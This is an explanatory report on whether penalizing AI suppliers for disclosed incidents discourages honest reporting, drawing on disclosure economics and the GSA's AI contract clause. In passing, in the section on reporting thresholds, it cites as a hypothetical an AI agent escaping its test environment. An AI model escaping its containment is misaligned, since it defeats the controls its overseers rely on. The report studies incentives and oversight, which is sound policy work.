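# Does Scoring Suppliers on Disclosed AI Incidents Suppress Honest Reporting?

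## What it means to score suppliers on disclosed AI incidents

Public agencies and companies buy many of their AI systems from outside firms, and they increasingly want these suppliers to report AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or did something unintended that could have caused harm. The same buyers award the next contract, and they may count a reported incident against the supplier that reported it. That gives suppliers a reason to report fewer incidents or to stop looking for them. Regulators and buyers in construction, medicine and aviation have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, but it is new for AI.

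In an invented example, a city wants an AI agent to process housing-benefit claims, and in its tender (the invitation to bid) it tells suppliers to list their incidents from the past three years. Supplier A lists fourteen. In two of them its system wrongly stopped a family's payments, and in the other twelve a clerk caught the mistake in time. Supplier B lists one incident, a wrongly stopped payment, and describes it in two sentences. The city gives up to 90 points for price and quality and up to 10 for incident history, taking off one point per incident until none are left. A scores 82 for price and quality and 0 for incident history. B scores 78 and 9, and wins by 87 to 82.

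A's system handled two million claims in those years and B's handled 100,000, so A reported 7 incidents per million claims and B reported 10. B may well be the safer supplier, but it may also keep worse logs or have left incidents out. The city can't tell which from the two answers, and the result gives A a reason to disclose less next time.

### What counts as an incident

Two honest suppliers can also mean different things by "incident". The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also requires harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim,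 2025) includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog, also include such events, according to the comparison of definitions in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

The wider meaning suits procurement better, because a buyer also wants to hear about near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not, such as an error that a clerk happened to catch. Near misses probably make up most of any full list. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The definition can therefore decide who wins the contract. If supplier A had counted only harmful events, it would have truthfully listed two incidents, scored 8 for its history and won by 90 to 87.

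A disclosed incident is one the buyer knows about because the supplier reported it. Concealment means knowing of a reportable incident and not reporting it, reporting it late, or reporting it misleadingly.

### Where a reported incident can cost a supplier

Many buyers send suppliers a questionnaire before anyone bids, and its wording can determine whether a disclosed incident counts against a supplier. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) advises buyers to ask how a supplier reports, investigates and fixes incidents, and who is responsible. These questions are about process, so a supplier with fourteen well-documented incidents could answer them very well. *AI Vendor Risk Assessment*, a checklist from the communications company Cision, is stricter. One of its criteria is that the vendor has "no history of significant data breaches or security incidents", so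 a supplier that admits to one such event fails that criterion however well it responded.

The buyer then checks that the bidder is fit to hold a contract, which US federal officials call a responsibility determination. A 2010 rule in the Federal Register governs how they use a federal database of contractors' records. If the database shows a termination for default or an earlier decision that the firm was unfit, officials must let the bidder respond before rejecting it on that ground. The rule does not list AI incidents, but if a reported incident is followed by a termination for default, that record can count against the supplier when it bids to agencies that never used its product.

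The scored evaluation comes next, and this is where the city in the example deducted points. After the award, the buyer can still suspend the system or terminate the contract, but contracts often contain few specific terms for doing so because of an AI incident. Kim and Kesari analyzed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026). They found that 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. More specific terms are arriving, including federal AI contract language that buyers could use immediately, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

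The last penalty comes when the contract ends and the buyer records a past-performance rating for the supplier, which later buyers consult. The US government keeps these ratings in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS).

At each of these points, the penalty can be either a formal deduction or a matter of discretion. A formal deduction follows a published rule, such as one point per incident, so the supplier can work out in advance how much a report will lower its score. With discretion, an evaluator reads the list of incidents and forms an impression. Congress recently considered moving the evaluation of defense contractors from discretion toward a formula. SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA*, a legal blog post, describes drafts of the 2026 defense authorization act that would have had officials record only negative events, using "a standardized scoring mechanism", and drop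 positive and neutral assessments. The final act did not include the change, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

Formulas may not silence suppliers any more than evaluators' discretion does, although they look harsher. Under a formula, a supplier knows how many points a report will lose, and the buyer can add points for prompt disclosure. Under discretion, the supplier has to guess, and a cautious sales director will assume a large penalty. Dropping the deduction from the tender doesn't remove the penalty, since the evaluators have still read the list of incidents. The same is true of forms that nobody meant as a test. GovRAMP's *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), from a US nonprofit that helps state and local governments vet cloud products, is a first point of contact with vendors and not a full evaluation. In a separate guide, GovRAMP advises buyers to look for a provider that can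 name its product's risks and limitations candidly. An evaluator who follows that advice might give supplier A extra credit for its list, while another might treat the same list as fourteen failures.

### Four things that "under-reporting" can mean

People who worry about under-reporting usually picture a supplier hiding an incident it knows about. This is the most obvious form of concealment, and it is risky because engineers, customers and injured people may all know what happened.

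A supplier can instead delay its report. If the city awards its contract in May, an incident from March that the supplier reports in June does not affect its score in that competition. Deadlines help, but they need a starting point. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A developer could still dispute when a puzzling log entry became a discovered incident.

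A supplier can also classify an event below the reporting threshold. Under the same California law, loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that escapes its test environment without injuring anyone can fall below the threshold. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, studied 18 AI incidents and concluded that nearly all appear to fall outside the law's definition, though they leave the legal question to a separate analysis. A buyer who copies a threshold like that into a tender will get short incident lists from every supplier.

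A supplier may classify an event as non-reportable in good faith or to avoid disclosing it. There is some evidence that this kind of avoidance harms consumers. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

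Finally, a supplier can have less to report by cutting its detection effort, which is what it spends on monitoring, testing and logging to find its own incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in July 2026, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both cases the company responsible held the main records and reviewed them only after an unrelated event prompted it to. Lemieux and Abouzeid regard the disclosed record as a known undercount. Developers monitored only part of their systems' activity, and outside researchers found agent activity earlier than any the developers had disclosed. None of this shows that a firm avoided searching for fear of losing sales, since the expense of searching huge logs could alone explain the limited searching.

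A penalty for concealment doesn't affect a supplier that doesn't look for incidents, because it can't conceal what it doesn't know about. The penalty could even give suppliers more reason not to look, since a firm that finds an incident must either report it or break the rules.

### Two reasonable worries

Penalties may discourage suppliers from reporting incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how firms trying to limit their liability suppress investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and finds no reason to expect AI to be different. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold firms accountable for them, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose reports would teach the most. *The California Report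 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better alongside safe harbors, which are rules that shield a reporter from stated penalties if the report meets set conditions.

The other worry is about the people the system affects. The families whose payments stopped did not choose the supplier and can't switch to another. State and local agencies also use AI in criminal justice, healthcare and education. If the city learns from an honest report that a system often cuts off eligible families, and buys it anyway to avoid discouraging honesty, it has failed those families. Officials also have a duty to choose reliable suppliers. According to GSA's *RFO Deviation Part 9*, a rule text from the US government's main purchasing agency, the federal fitness check, for example, exists so that only qualified and reliable contractors receive awards.

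Consequences for disclosed incidents may also make suppliers safer. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, and Wei and Heim suggest that the laws may have deterred unsafe practices. These laws impose a legal duty to report to an enforcement official, so the finding applies only loosely to a buyer scoring its suppliers. Still, it suggests that reports can do good even when they have consequences for the company reporting.

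### What direct evidence would look like

The number of reports alone can't show whether scoring suppresses honest reporting, because it falls both when systems get safer and when suppliers disclose fewer of their incidents. A good study would compare reporting before and after a buyer introduced a scoring rule. It would divide the number of incidents by how much the systems were used, and check the reports against an independent count. Ideally, it would also track reporting to similar buyers without such a rule, since AI systems change quickly for other reasons.

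Suppose suppliers report 40 incidents per million tasks before the rule and 20 after it. If the independent count falls from 50 to 25, suppliers are still reporting 80% of incidents and the systems have become safer. If the independent count stays at 50, suppliers are now reporting only 40% of incidents and the rule has probably suppressed reports. Someone would have to inspect suppliers' logs to learn whether they hid incidents or stopped looking for them.

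Other fields have managed to count incidents independently. Dolbeer, whose work Wei and Heim cite, estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Besides the main source, at least ten others contributed reports, including air traffic staff. The closest equivalent for AI is the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on press coverage rather than suppliers' own reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 incidents added to the database between February and April 2026, some of them older events. These records can help catch a supplier that left out an incident the press covered, but they can't provide an incident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks produced the 109 incidents, and near misses inside a benefits office rarely make the news. Paid inspectors could do better if they were truly independent,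 but Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, found that cloud suppliers pay the assessors who verify their security claims for the US government.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made this before-and-after comparison for AI suppliers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It is based on 39 disclosure forms that AI vendors had completed for US local governments and on interviews with 19 vendors and officials. The form has 23 open questions, which vendors can answer at any length. Sixteen of the 39 completed forms earned top marks for explaining the product's purpose and limits. Twenty-two earned the lowest mark on training data, and 21 reported no performance results.

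Vendors said they held back because they expected competitors to get their answers through public-records laws and because they worried about legal risk. Some could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and could not see inside it. But one vendor had found that sharing more brought better opportunities with state and local governments, and an official described a supplier that trusted the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'" and so gave an imperfect but honest answer.

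AI vendors do limit what they tell buyers, and trust seems to make them a little more open. Kuehnert and colleagues' study doesn't show how much more a scoring rule would make them hold back, because it did not cover incidents and no buyer in it changed its scoring. Many of the forms were also public, so the fear of losing points can't be separated from the fear of rivals reading the answers. The closest evidence to a measurement comes from older cases, in which contractors, doctors and pilots worked under rules that punished or protected their reporting.

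## When a penalty on reports makes concealment pay

A supplier that finds an incident in its own system can report it or keep quiet. If it reports, it takes a loss for certain, mostly because it becomes less likely to win later contracts. Call that loss s. If it keeps quiet, it loses nothing unless the incident comes to light some other way, for example through a customer or a former employee. The chance of that is the discovery probability, q. The supplier then takes a larger loss, S, which covers both the incident and the attempt to hide it. Keeping quiet costs q × S on average, so a supplier that looks only at money reports a known incident when

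s < q × S.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) derived nearly the same condition for people deciding whether to report their own harmful acts to the authorities.

Suppose the next contract is worth $5 million in profit, and reporting an incident cuts the supplier's chance of winning it by ten percentage points. The report then costs the supplier $500,000 on average. If getting caught concealing an incident costs $3 million, the break-even value of q, the chance of discovery, is $500,000 divided by $3 million, or one in six. At a 10% chance of discovery, concealment costs $300,000 on average, so the supplier conceals. At 25%, it costs $750,000, so the supplier reports.

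Real firms will not follow this threshold exactly. A small firm that could not survive a $3 million loss may report even when q is somewhat below one in six. A sales manager whose bonus depends on this year's contracts, and who may leave before the incident comes out, has a reason to conceal it even when q is well above one in six.

The inequality also covers only one incident at a time, but in a tender a supplier may have to hide several to gain anything. In the invented city tender, supplier A listed fourteen incidents and lost by five points. Leaving out one would have gained A nothing, because its incident score would still have been zero. To win, A would have had to hide at least ten. If each hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming to light, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten does. If getting caught costs $3 million, hiding all ten costs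 almost $2 million on average. A supplier that would readily hide one incident might therefore not risk hiding ten.

### The choice not to look

A supplier can avoid this decision by never finding the incident. Suppose an incident the supplier never knew about costs it $1 million if it comes to light, less than the $3 million for a concealed one, because the buyer can blame the supplier for the harm but not for a cover-up. At a 25% chance of discovery, not knowing about the incident costs the supplier $250,000 on average, half the cost of an honest report. Even a supplier that would report every incident it found is therefore financially better off not finding this one.

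Average cost per incident, when a report costs $500,000:

| Chance of discovery | Report it | Conceal it | Never find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $500,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 60% | $500,000 | $1,800,000 | $600,000 |

On these figures, looking starts to pay only when the chance of discovery passes 50%.

A buyer could respond by penalizing reports less. If s falls from $500,000 to $200,000 and the chance of discovery is 25%, reporting costs the supplier less than either concealing or not knowing, so it has a reason both to look for incidents and to report them.

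A larger penalty for concealment can get suppliers to report the incidents they know about, but it doesn't encourage them to look for others. If the buyer doubles S to $6 million, a supplier facing a 10% chance of discovery will report a known incident, because concealing it now has an expected cost of $600,000, compared with $500,000 for reporting it. An incident the supplier never found still has an expected cost of only $100,000. The supplier also has less reason to look than before, because the cheapest way to deal with a known incident now costs $500,000 instead of $300,000.

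The lower s doesn't fully solve the problem either. At a 10% chance of discovery, not knowing about an incident costs the supplier $100,000, which is still less than the $200,000 cost of reporting it. Monitoring also costs money. At a 25% chance, the supplier saves only $50,000 per incident by looking, so it won't look if finding each incident costs more than that.

These figures leave out the best reason to look, though, which is that a supplier can repair a fault it knows about. An AI fault can recur because every copy of the system shares it. Suppose a fault would cause three incidents if nobody fixed it, and each would cost the supplier $250,000 on average if the supplier never found out. Reporting the first incident for $500,000 and fixing the fault is then cheaper than losing $750,000 by not looking. Suppliers are probably least tempted to avoid looking when faults recur, and most tempted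 when failures are rare and a repair would do little to prevent them.

### How a raw count can rank suppliers backwards

This example gives the two invented suppliers new figures and the same number of claims, so neither has more exposure. Supplier A's system has 10 incidents in a year, and A detects 8 and reports all 8. Supplier B's system has 30 incidents, and B detects 3 and reports all 3. A city that counts reports will rank B as safer, although B's system fails three times as often. Under the rule of one point off per reported incident, A would score 2 out of 10 and B 7.

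Neither supplier concealed anything, but the ranking is still wrong because A finds 80% of its incidents and B finds 10%. Before buying monitoring as good as A's, B can work out that it would report 24 incidents the next year and its score would fall from 7 to 0, even though its system would fail just as often.

Construction clients who screen contractors by injury rates face a similar problem, and dividing by hours worked or claims handled doesn't solve it. The buyer needs each supplier's detection rate. Dividing A's 8 reports by 0.8 gives the true 10, and dividing B's 3 by 0.1 gives the true 30. To estimate the rate, the city could pay someone to check a random sample of claims. If the checker found ten of B's incidents and B had reported only one, B's detection rate is probably about 10%. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the city doesn't need much precision to tell 10% from 80%.

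### Would buyers assume the worst about silence?

So far the buyer has taken short lists at face value. A more suspicious buyer would treat silence as a bad sign, and according to a well-known argument, this suspicion alone should lead suppliers to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may reveal as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six. He therefore does best to state the true number.

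The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose suppliers' incident totals run from 0 to 10, with every total equally common. If the buyer assumes that a silent supplier has the average of five, every supplier with four or fewer gains by disclosing. The remaining suppliers average 7.5, so those with five, six or seven now gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the supplier with ten incidents has nothing to gain. A penalty on reports would then not discourage honest reporting, because the buyer would score a silent supplier at least as harshly as one that disclosed.

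Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom also showed that if the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favorable ones. If a tender form had room for only three incidents, suppliers would probably report the three that make them look best.

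Both economists assume that sellers tell the truth and that buyers can check it at no cost. A buyer of AI can often check that a reported incident happened, but checking that the list is complete is much harder. Milgrom acknowledged this problem. His result requires the buyer to be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and an AI supplier's customers usually can't. To make hiding as tempting as possible, Grossman also assumes that the seller will never deal with the buyer again. Most AI suppliers want renewals, so in this respect they have more reason to be open than Grossman's seller.

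The most important assumption is that the buyer knows the seller has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without helping its competitors. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the case in which investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In that case, some managers disclose and others don't. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) attribute this to a "benefit of doubt". Because some silent managers know nothing, investors can't treat all silence as the worst possible news, so managers with fairly bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

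The effect can be large. Suppose half of the same suppliers, with totals from 0 to 10, keep no usable records. They have nothing to disclose, and they average five incidents. If the suppliers that do keep records stay silent whenever they have six or more incidents, the average for all silent suppliers is about 5.9. A supplier with five incidents then looks better if it discloses, and one with six looks slightly better if it doesn't, so no supplier has a reason to change. The buyer never gets a report from the suppliers that know they have the most incidents. If only a tenth of suppliers lacked records, only those with eight or more recorded incidents would look better by staying silent.

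AI procurement resembles this case more than the apple seller's. Developers have monitored only part of their systems' activity, and in Kuehnert and colleagues' study of disclosure forms, some vendors couldn't answer questions because they had built on another company's model. An empty incident list may therefore be honest. According to the Duke notes, silence is also ambiguous when disclosure itself is costly, because a manager may have decent news that isn't good enough to cover the cost. AI vendors who fear that competitors will read their answers are in that position.

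A buyer can reduce the ambiguity by finding out what a supplier can know. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms disclose worse news as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has any news to disclose. A city should therefore ask which logs a supplier keeps and who reviews them before asking how many incidents it had. Jung and Kwon note that when investors learn bad news on their own and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, a supplier that answers a newspaper story about stopped payments with a precise count of affected families may have had that count before the story ran.

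Grossman also describes an approach that doesn't need verified lists. A carmaker can't easily prove how well it built a car, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, so it can offer a warranty against breakdowns. If it offers less than full cover, buyers should suspect the car. An AI supplier could similarly agree to pay for every benefit wrongly stopped, which the affected family would notice even if the supplier didn't. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, and a benefits system can also fail because the city feeds it bad data. A supplier might refuse full cover for that reason alone.

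### Charging less for those who come forward

If suspicion doesn't get suppliers to disclose incidents, a buyer can set the penalties so that suppliers are better off reporting. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, people decide whether to do something harmful, and an authority examines a share of the population and fines anyone it finds has done it. They then let people come forward and pay a smaller, certain fine without being examined. This fine is equal to the average fine for staying silent, or slightly below it. With a 25% chance of discovery and a $3 million penalty, it would be at most $750,000. Anyone who does harm faces the same average fine as before, so the penalties deter just as well, and the authority saves money by not examining those who come forward.

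This argument supports reducing the penalty for people who report, not waiving it. The discount should be larger when discovery is less likely. It is 75% in the example, and would be 90% if the chance of discovery were only 10%. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore reduce the penalty more for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence than for someone who confesses when the police have nearly finished the case. They thought the discounts in use were often too small to get people to report.

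They also worked out that when people can commit acts of differing seriousness, the authority should most often examine those who report nothing and never examine those who admit to the most harmful acts. A buyer following this advice would spend its audit budget on suppliers with short incident lists. The city would check B, with its three reports, before A, with its eight, whereas an official who reads a long list as a warning would check A first.

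Kaplow and Shavell wrote mainly about public law enforcement, but they suggest that the same logic applies to private contracts, such as an employer's policy of punishing staff less if they admit to drug use or theft. They also show that self-reporting keeps its advantage when people dislike risk and when examiners make mistakes.

The model also assumes that people know what they have done, whereas an AI supplier often has to pay to find out. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that doesn't realize it is using a regulated toxic chemical, but they treat this as a reason why reporting falls short in practice and don't include the search for information in the model. In the example, a charge just under $750,000 is low enough to get suppliers to report every incident they know about, but a supplier that doesn't look for incidents pays only $250,000 on average. To get suppliers to look as well,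 the charge has to be below $250,000 minus the cost of monitoring per incident found.

The authority in the model also chooses how likely discovery is, but an AI supplier has some control over q, since an auditor can't examine logs that the supplier never kept. A single buyer also doesn't control all of s. The city may promise not to deduct any points, but if its tender files are public, other customers and journalists will read the incident list and react as they like.

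Kaplow and Shavell also assume that collecting a fine causes society no loss, because the money only changes hands. A deduction that moves a contract from A to B does cause a loss, because the city gets a worse system and more families lose their payments by mistake. A buyer should probably deduct less for a report than the formula implies, at least until it can tell A and B apart.

The right penalty for near misses may be zero. Kaplow and Shavell find that when reports cost money to process, it may not be worth having people report and pay for acts that do little harm. They mention only in passing that reports can help limit damage, as when a firm gives early warning of a toxic spill. A buyer who wants to learn from near misses still has a reason to collect the reports, but without a penalty.

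### Penalties that discourage firms from policing themselves

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) examine how the law should treat companies whose employees break it, including companies that would rather not look for violations. Under strict liability, a company pays for every violation that comes to light, however careful it was. Monitoring can reduce what the company pays by deterring some employees from breaking the law, but it can also increase it by creating evidence of the remaining violations that the government may obtain.

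In their example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the government detects each violation with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring therefore cuts misconduct by 40% but raises the expected fines by 50%. A bigger fine makes monitoring even less worthwhile for the company. Monitoring adds $500,000 to the expected fines if each fine is $1 million, and $5 million if each is $10 million.

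The city deducts one point per incident however careful the supplier was, so the deduction works like strict liability. Arlen and Kraakman's employees behave better under monitoring because they fear getting caught, but an AI system has no bonus or job to lose, so monitoring it prevents incidents mainly when the supplier uses the findings to make repairs. Repairs could work better than deterrence. If they cut the five violations in the example to one, the company would expect to pay half a fine instead of a whole one, and monitoring would pay for itself even under strict liability as long as it cost less than half a fine. A supplier that can't find the cause of a failure gets little from monitoring except more evidence against itself.

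Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is a duty to monitor. In its simplest form, a company that monitors properly pays nothing when an employee breaks the law, and one that fails to monitor pays a penalty large enough to make monitoring cheaper. AI buyers can act earlier than courts, which usually see a company only after something has gone wrong. A buyer can inspect a supplier's logs and alerts before awarding the contract, and mark the supplier down for poor monitoring whether or not any incident has come to light. The penalty for not looking then no longer depends on q, which kept it so low in the earlier figures.

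A duty alone would be too lenient on companies that monitor carefully. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes will do too much risky business and have less reason to take precautions that no rule specifies. They prefer a combination in which companies that neglect their duties pay the most, while companies that meet them still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. For $1 million of harm and a 50% chance of detection, that is $2 million. A buyer who followed the same principle would reward A for finding and reporting its incidents, but would still count against it the families whose payments its system stopped.

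Arlen and Kraakman also assume that someone can judge what good monitoring is. This is fairly easy in one of their examples, a brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls. For an AI agent that takes millions of actions, a buyer would have to decide how many of them a careful supplier would log and how many a person should review. Suppliers will monitor too little if the standard is too low and spend too much if it is too high. Arlen and Kraakman still favor a monitoring duty, because even a poorly specified one gets companies to do some monitoring, while strict liability may get them to do none.

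## AI contract clauses that require suppliers to report

On October 19, 2026, a clause took effect in AI contracts awarded by the US General Services Administration (GSA). It requires suppliers to report some kinds of problems to the contracting officer, who manages the contract. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature. It applies only if government data goes into or comes out of the LLM, and it exempts suppliers that use LLMs only in their internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

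The clause will probably affect most firms that sell AI to the federal government. Other agencies buy through GSA's contracts, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the clause to apply to those contracts too. Another firm, Bradley (2026), notes that a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, tells all agencies to adopt similar requirements. Bradley expects a government-wide rule to follow. A third firm, Baker Botts, warned in *GSA's New AI Clause*, which covers an earlier draft, that holders of GSA's standing contracts would have 60 days to accept the terms or lose access to that market.

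### How the reporting duties changed

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to report any "confirmed or suspected" security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They had to notify the contracting officer and file a form with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The notice had to cover, as far as the supplier knew, what had happened, which data it might affect, what the supplier had done so far, how long a full fix would take and how to prevent a repeat. The supplier then had to send daily updates until it had resolved the incident, and had to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

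In June GSA published a second draft for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents but dropped the words "confirmed or suspected". A supplier with a puzzling log entry could read that change as permission to wait until it was sure an incident had occurred. The draft also added a duty to report "any known non-adherence to this clause" within 72 hours. The final version narrows this to a material violation.

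| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier breaks the clause | No separate notice | Notice of any known breach within 72 hours | Notice of a material violation within 72 hours |
| A change materially weakens guardrails or performance | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days |
| Government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |
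| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | No cap | Cap set by each contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The financial penalty therefore became smaller and easier to predict, while the government's power to suspend a system became broader. A supplier deciding whether to report can work out the most it would owe for taking the system out of service, but not how likely a report is to lead to a suspension.

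These duties also depend on what the supplier knows. Under the June draft, reporting deadlines began to run when a supplier discovered an incident, knew of a breach or identified a harmful change. A supplier that doesn't look for problems can go a long time without triggering any of these deadlines.

### Many AI incidents fall outside the clause

If supplier A from the city tender had sold the same system to a federal agency, it could probably have complied with the GSA clause without reporting any of its fourteen incidents. All fourteen could have occurred without a security breach or a change that weakened the system. An occasional wrong answer is also unlikely to be a material violation since, as Will reports, the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM accurate.

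The draft clause took its definition of a security incident from a 2014 federal cybersecurity law. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that this definition gave firms no guidance on which AI incidents to report. It asked GSA to define AI incidents separately, with criteria suited to the risks of LLMs. Depending on its wording, a separate definition could have required suppliers to report wrongly stopped payments or expressly excluded such payments from the reporting duty.

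Both drafts also let the government learn about errors by requesting documents on a system's known limitations, "truthfulness concerns" and performance. But these requests covered existing commercial documentation, so a supplier that had never written up its near misses would have had little to hand over.

The rules on government data could also make errors harder for suppliers to find. The March draft called for "eyes off" handling, which let a supplier's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The June draft required automated controls to keep staff from seeing the data in normal operations. Government data includes the system's outputs, so a supplier might be unable to read the ones that contain errors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to clarify whether staff could still review outputs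 for safety or quality.

Agencies have good privacy reasons to limit suppliers' access to files, especially benefits files. But if the supplier can't read the files, the agency has to find many of the errors itself. The March draft partly addressed this by requiring suppliers to let agencies raise operational concerns without classifying them as incidents. An agency could then tell a supplier about a bad decision without starting a formal process, which might make both sides more willing to discuss it.

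The Coalition also objected that the June draft barred a supplier from using feedback containing government data to improve its system, even if an automated process had generated the feedback. It argued that a supplier that found a defect this way could not fix it in its commercial product. This reading seems too broad, because the restriction covered only feedback that contained government data and confidential information. Still, the draft counted logs among the outputs the government owned, so a supplier might often have been unsure whether the restriction applied. According to Wiley, the final clause excludes technical system-level information from those outputs. This change should make repairs easier and give suppliers more reason to look for faults.

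GSA can also look for faults without the supplier's help. The final clause keeps GSA's right to run automated tests of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. The March draft required suppliers to provide the tools for this and allowed the government to keep its test questions secret. Secret tests make it harder for a supplier to hide a persistent fault, since it can't prepare for them. They are much less likely to reveal a single past wrong decision, so they raise the probability of discovery far more for some incidents than for others.

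### What can happen after a report

Suppose a supplier updates an AI agent that helps a federal agency process benefit claims, then notices that the new version often skips a check before stopping a payment. The update has materially weakened the system, so the supplier has seven days to tell the government. Under the June draft, the notice would have had to describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any new limitations.

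The government can suspend the system at once, which may be the right decision because families could lose payments while the supplier works on a fix. The contracting officer could also end the contract for cause if the problem amounts to a serious failure to perform. On a $4 million order, the supplier would then pay at most $1 million of the decommissioning costs. It would also lose its expected remaining earnings from the order, and the termination would count against it in later bids.

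If the fault had also exposed claimants' data, the supplier would have to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours, file the CISA form and send daily updates, assuming the final clause keeps the June wording on security incidents. The daily updates give it a modest extra reason to hope that an event doesn't count as an incident. Having to report to two agencies could also make it riskier to tell only one, because a supplier that told CISA but not its customer could be caught if the two shared information.

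Officials could later mention the episode in the supplier's past-performance rating. The March draft did not prevent this, and Will reports no such protection in the final version. The March draft did bar the government from disclosing a supplier's confidential documents unless the law required it. That would ease suppliers' fear that competitors will read their answers, but officials could still use the documents when they judge the supplier.

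GSA's general rules on contractors give suppliers some protection at the next award and should keep one bad episode from shutting them out indefinitely. The rules approved in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) require a contracting officer who finds a bidder unfit to explain why in writing, so that the bidder can correct the problem. Officers should also avoid repeatedly finding a firm unfit based on the same past-performance information, because repeated rejections can amount to an unofficial ban.

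These protections cover only formal findings that a bidder is unfit. They don't apply when an evaluator reads about the skipped check and scores the supplier's next bid slightly lower. The lower score could still lose the supplier the contract, as it did for supplier A in the city tender.

The same rules could be harsh on AI suppliers whose customers share a model. GSA can refer a firm for possible debarment, a formal ban on winning government contracts, over serious performance deficiencies. Deficiencies that persist or "apply to more than one contract" may warrant it. If five agencies use the same faulty version of an agent, an honest supplier may have to send five notices about one fault. An official could treat those notices as a single mistake that the supplier handled well, or as a pattern across five contracts. The supplier would have 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment, and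 could ask to see the record and argue its case.

Concealing a violation can also be expensive. The budget office called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", and Baker Botts warned that this phrase could expose suppliers to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Under the act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The act also treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a supplier that purposely avoids looking for violations may still be liable. Deliberate ignorance would be much harder to prove against a firm that merely spent little on monitoring.

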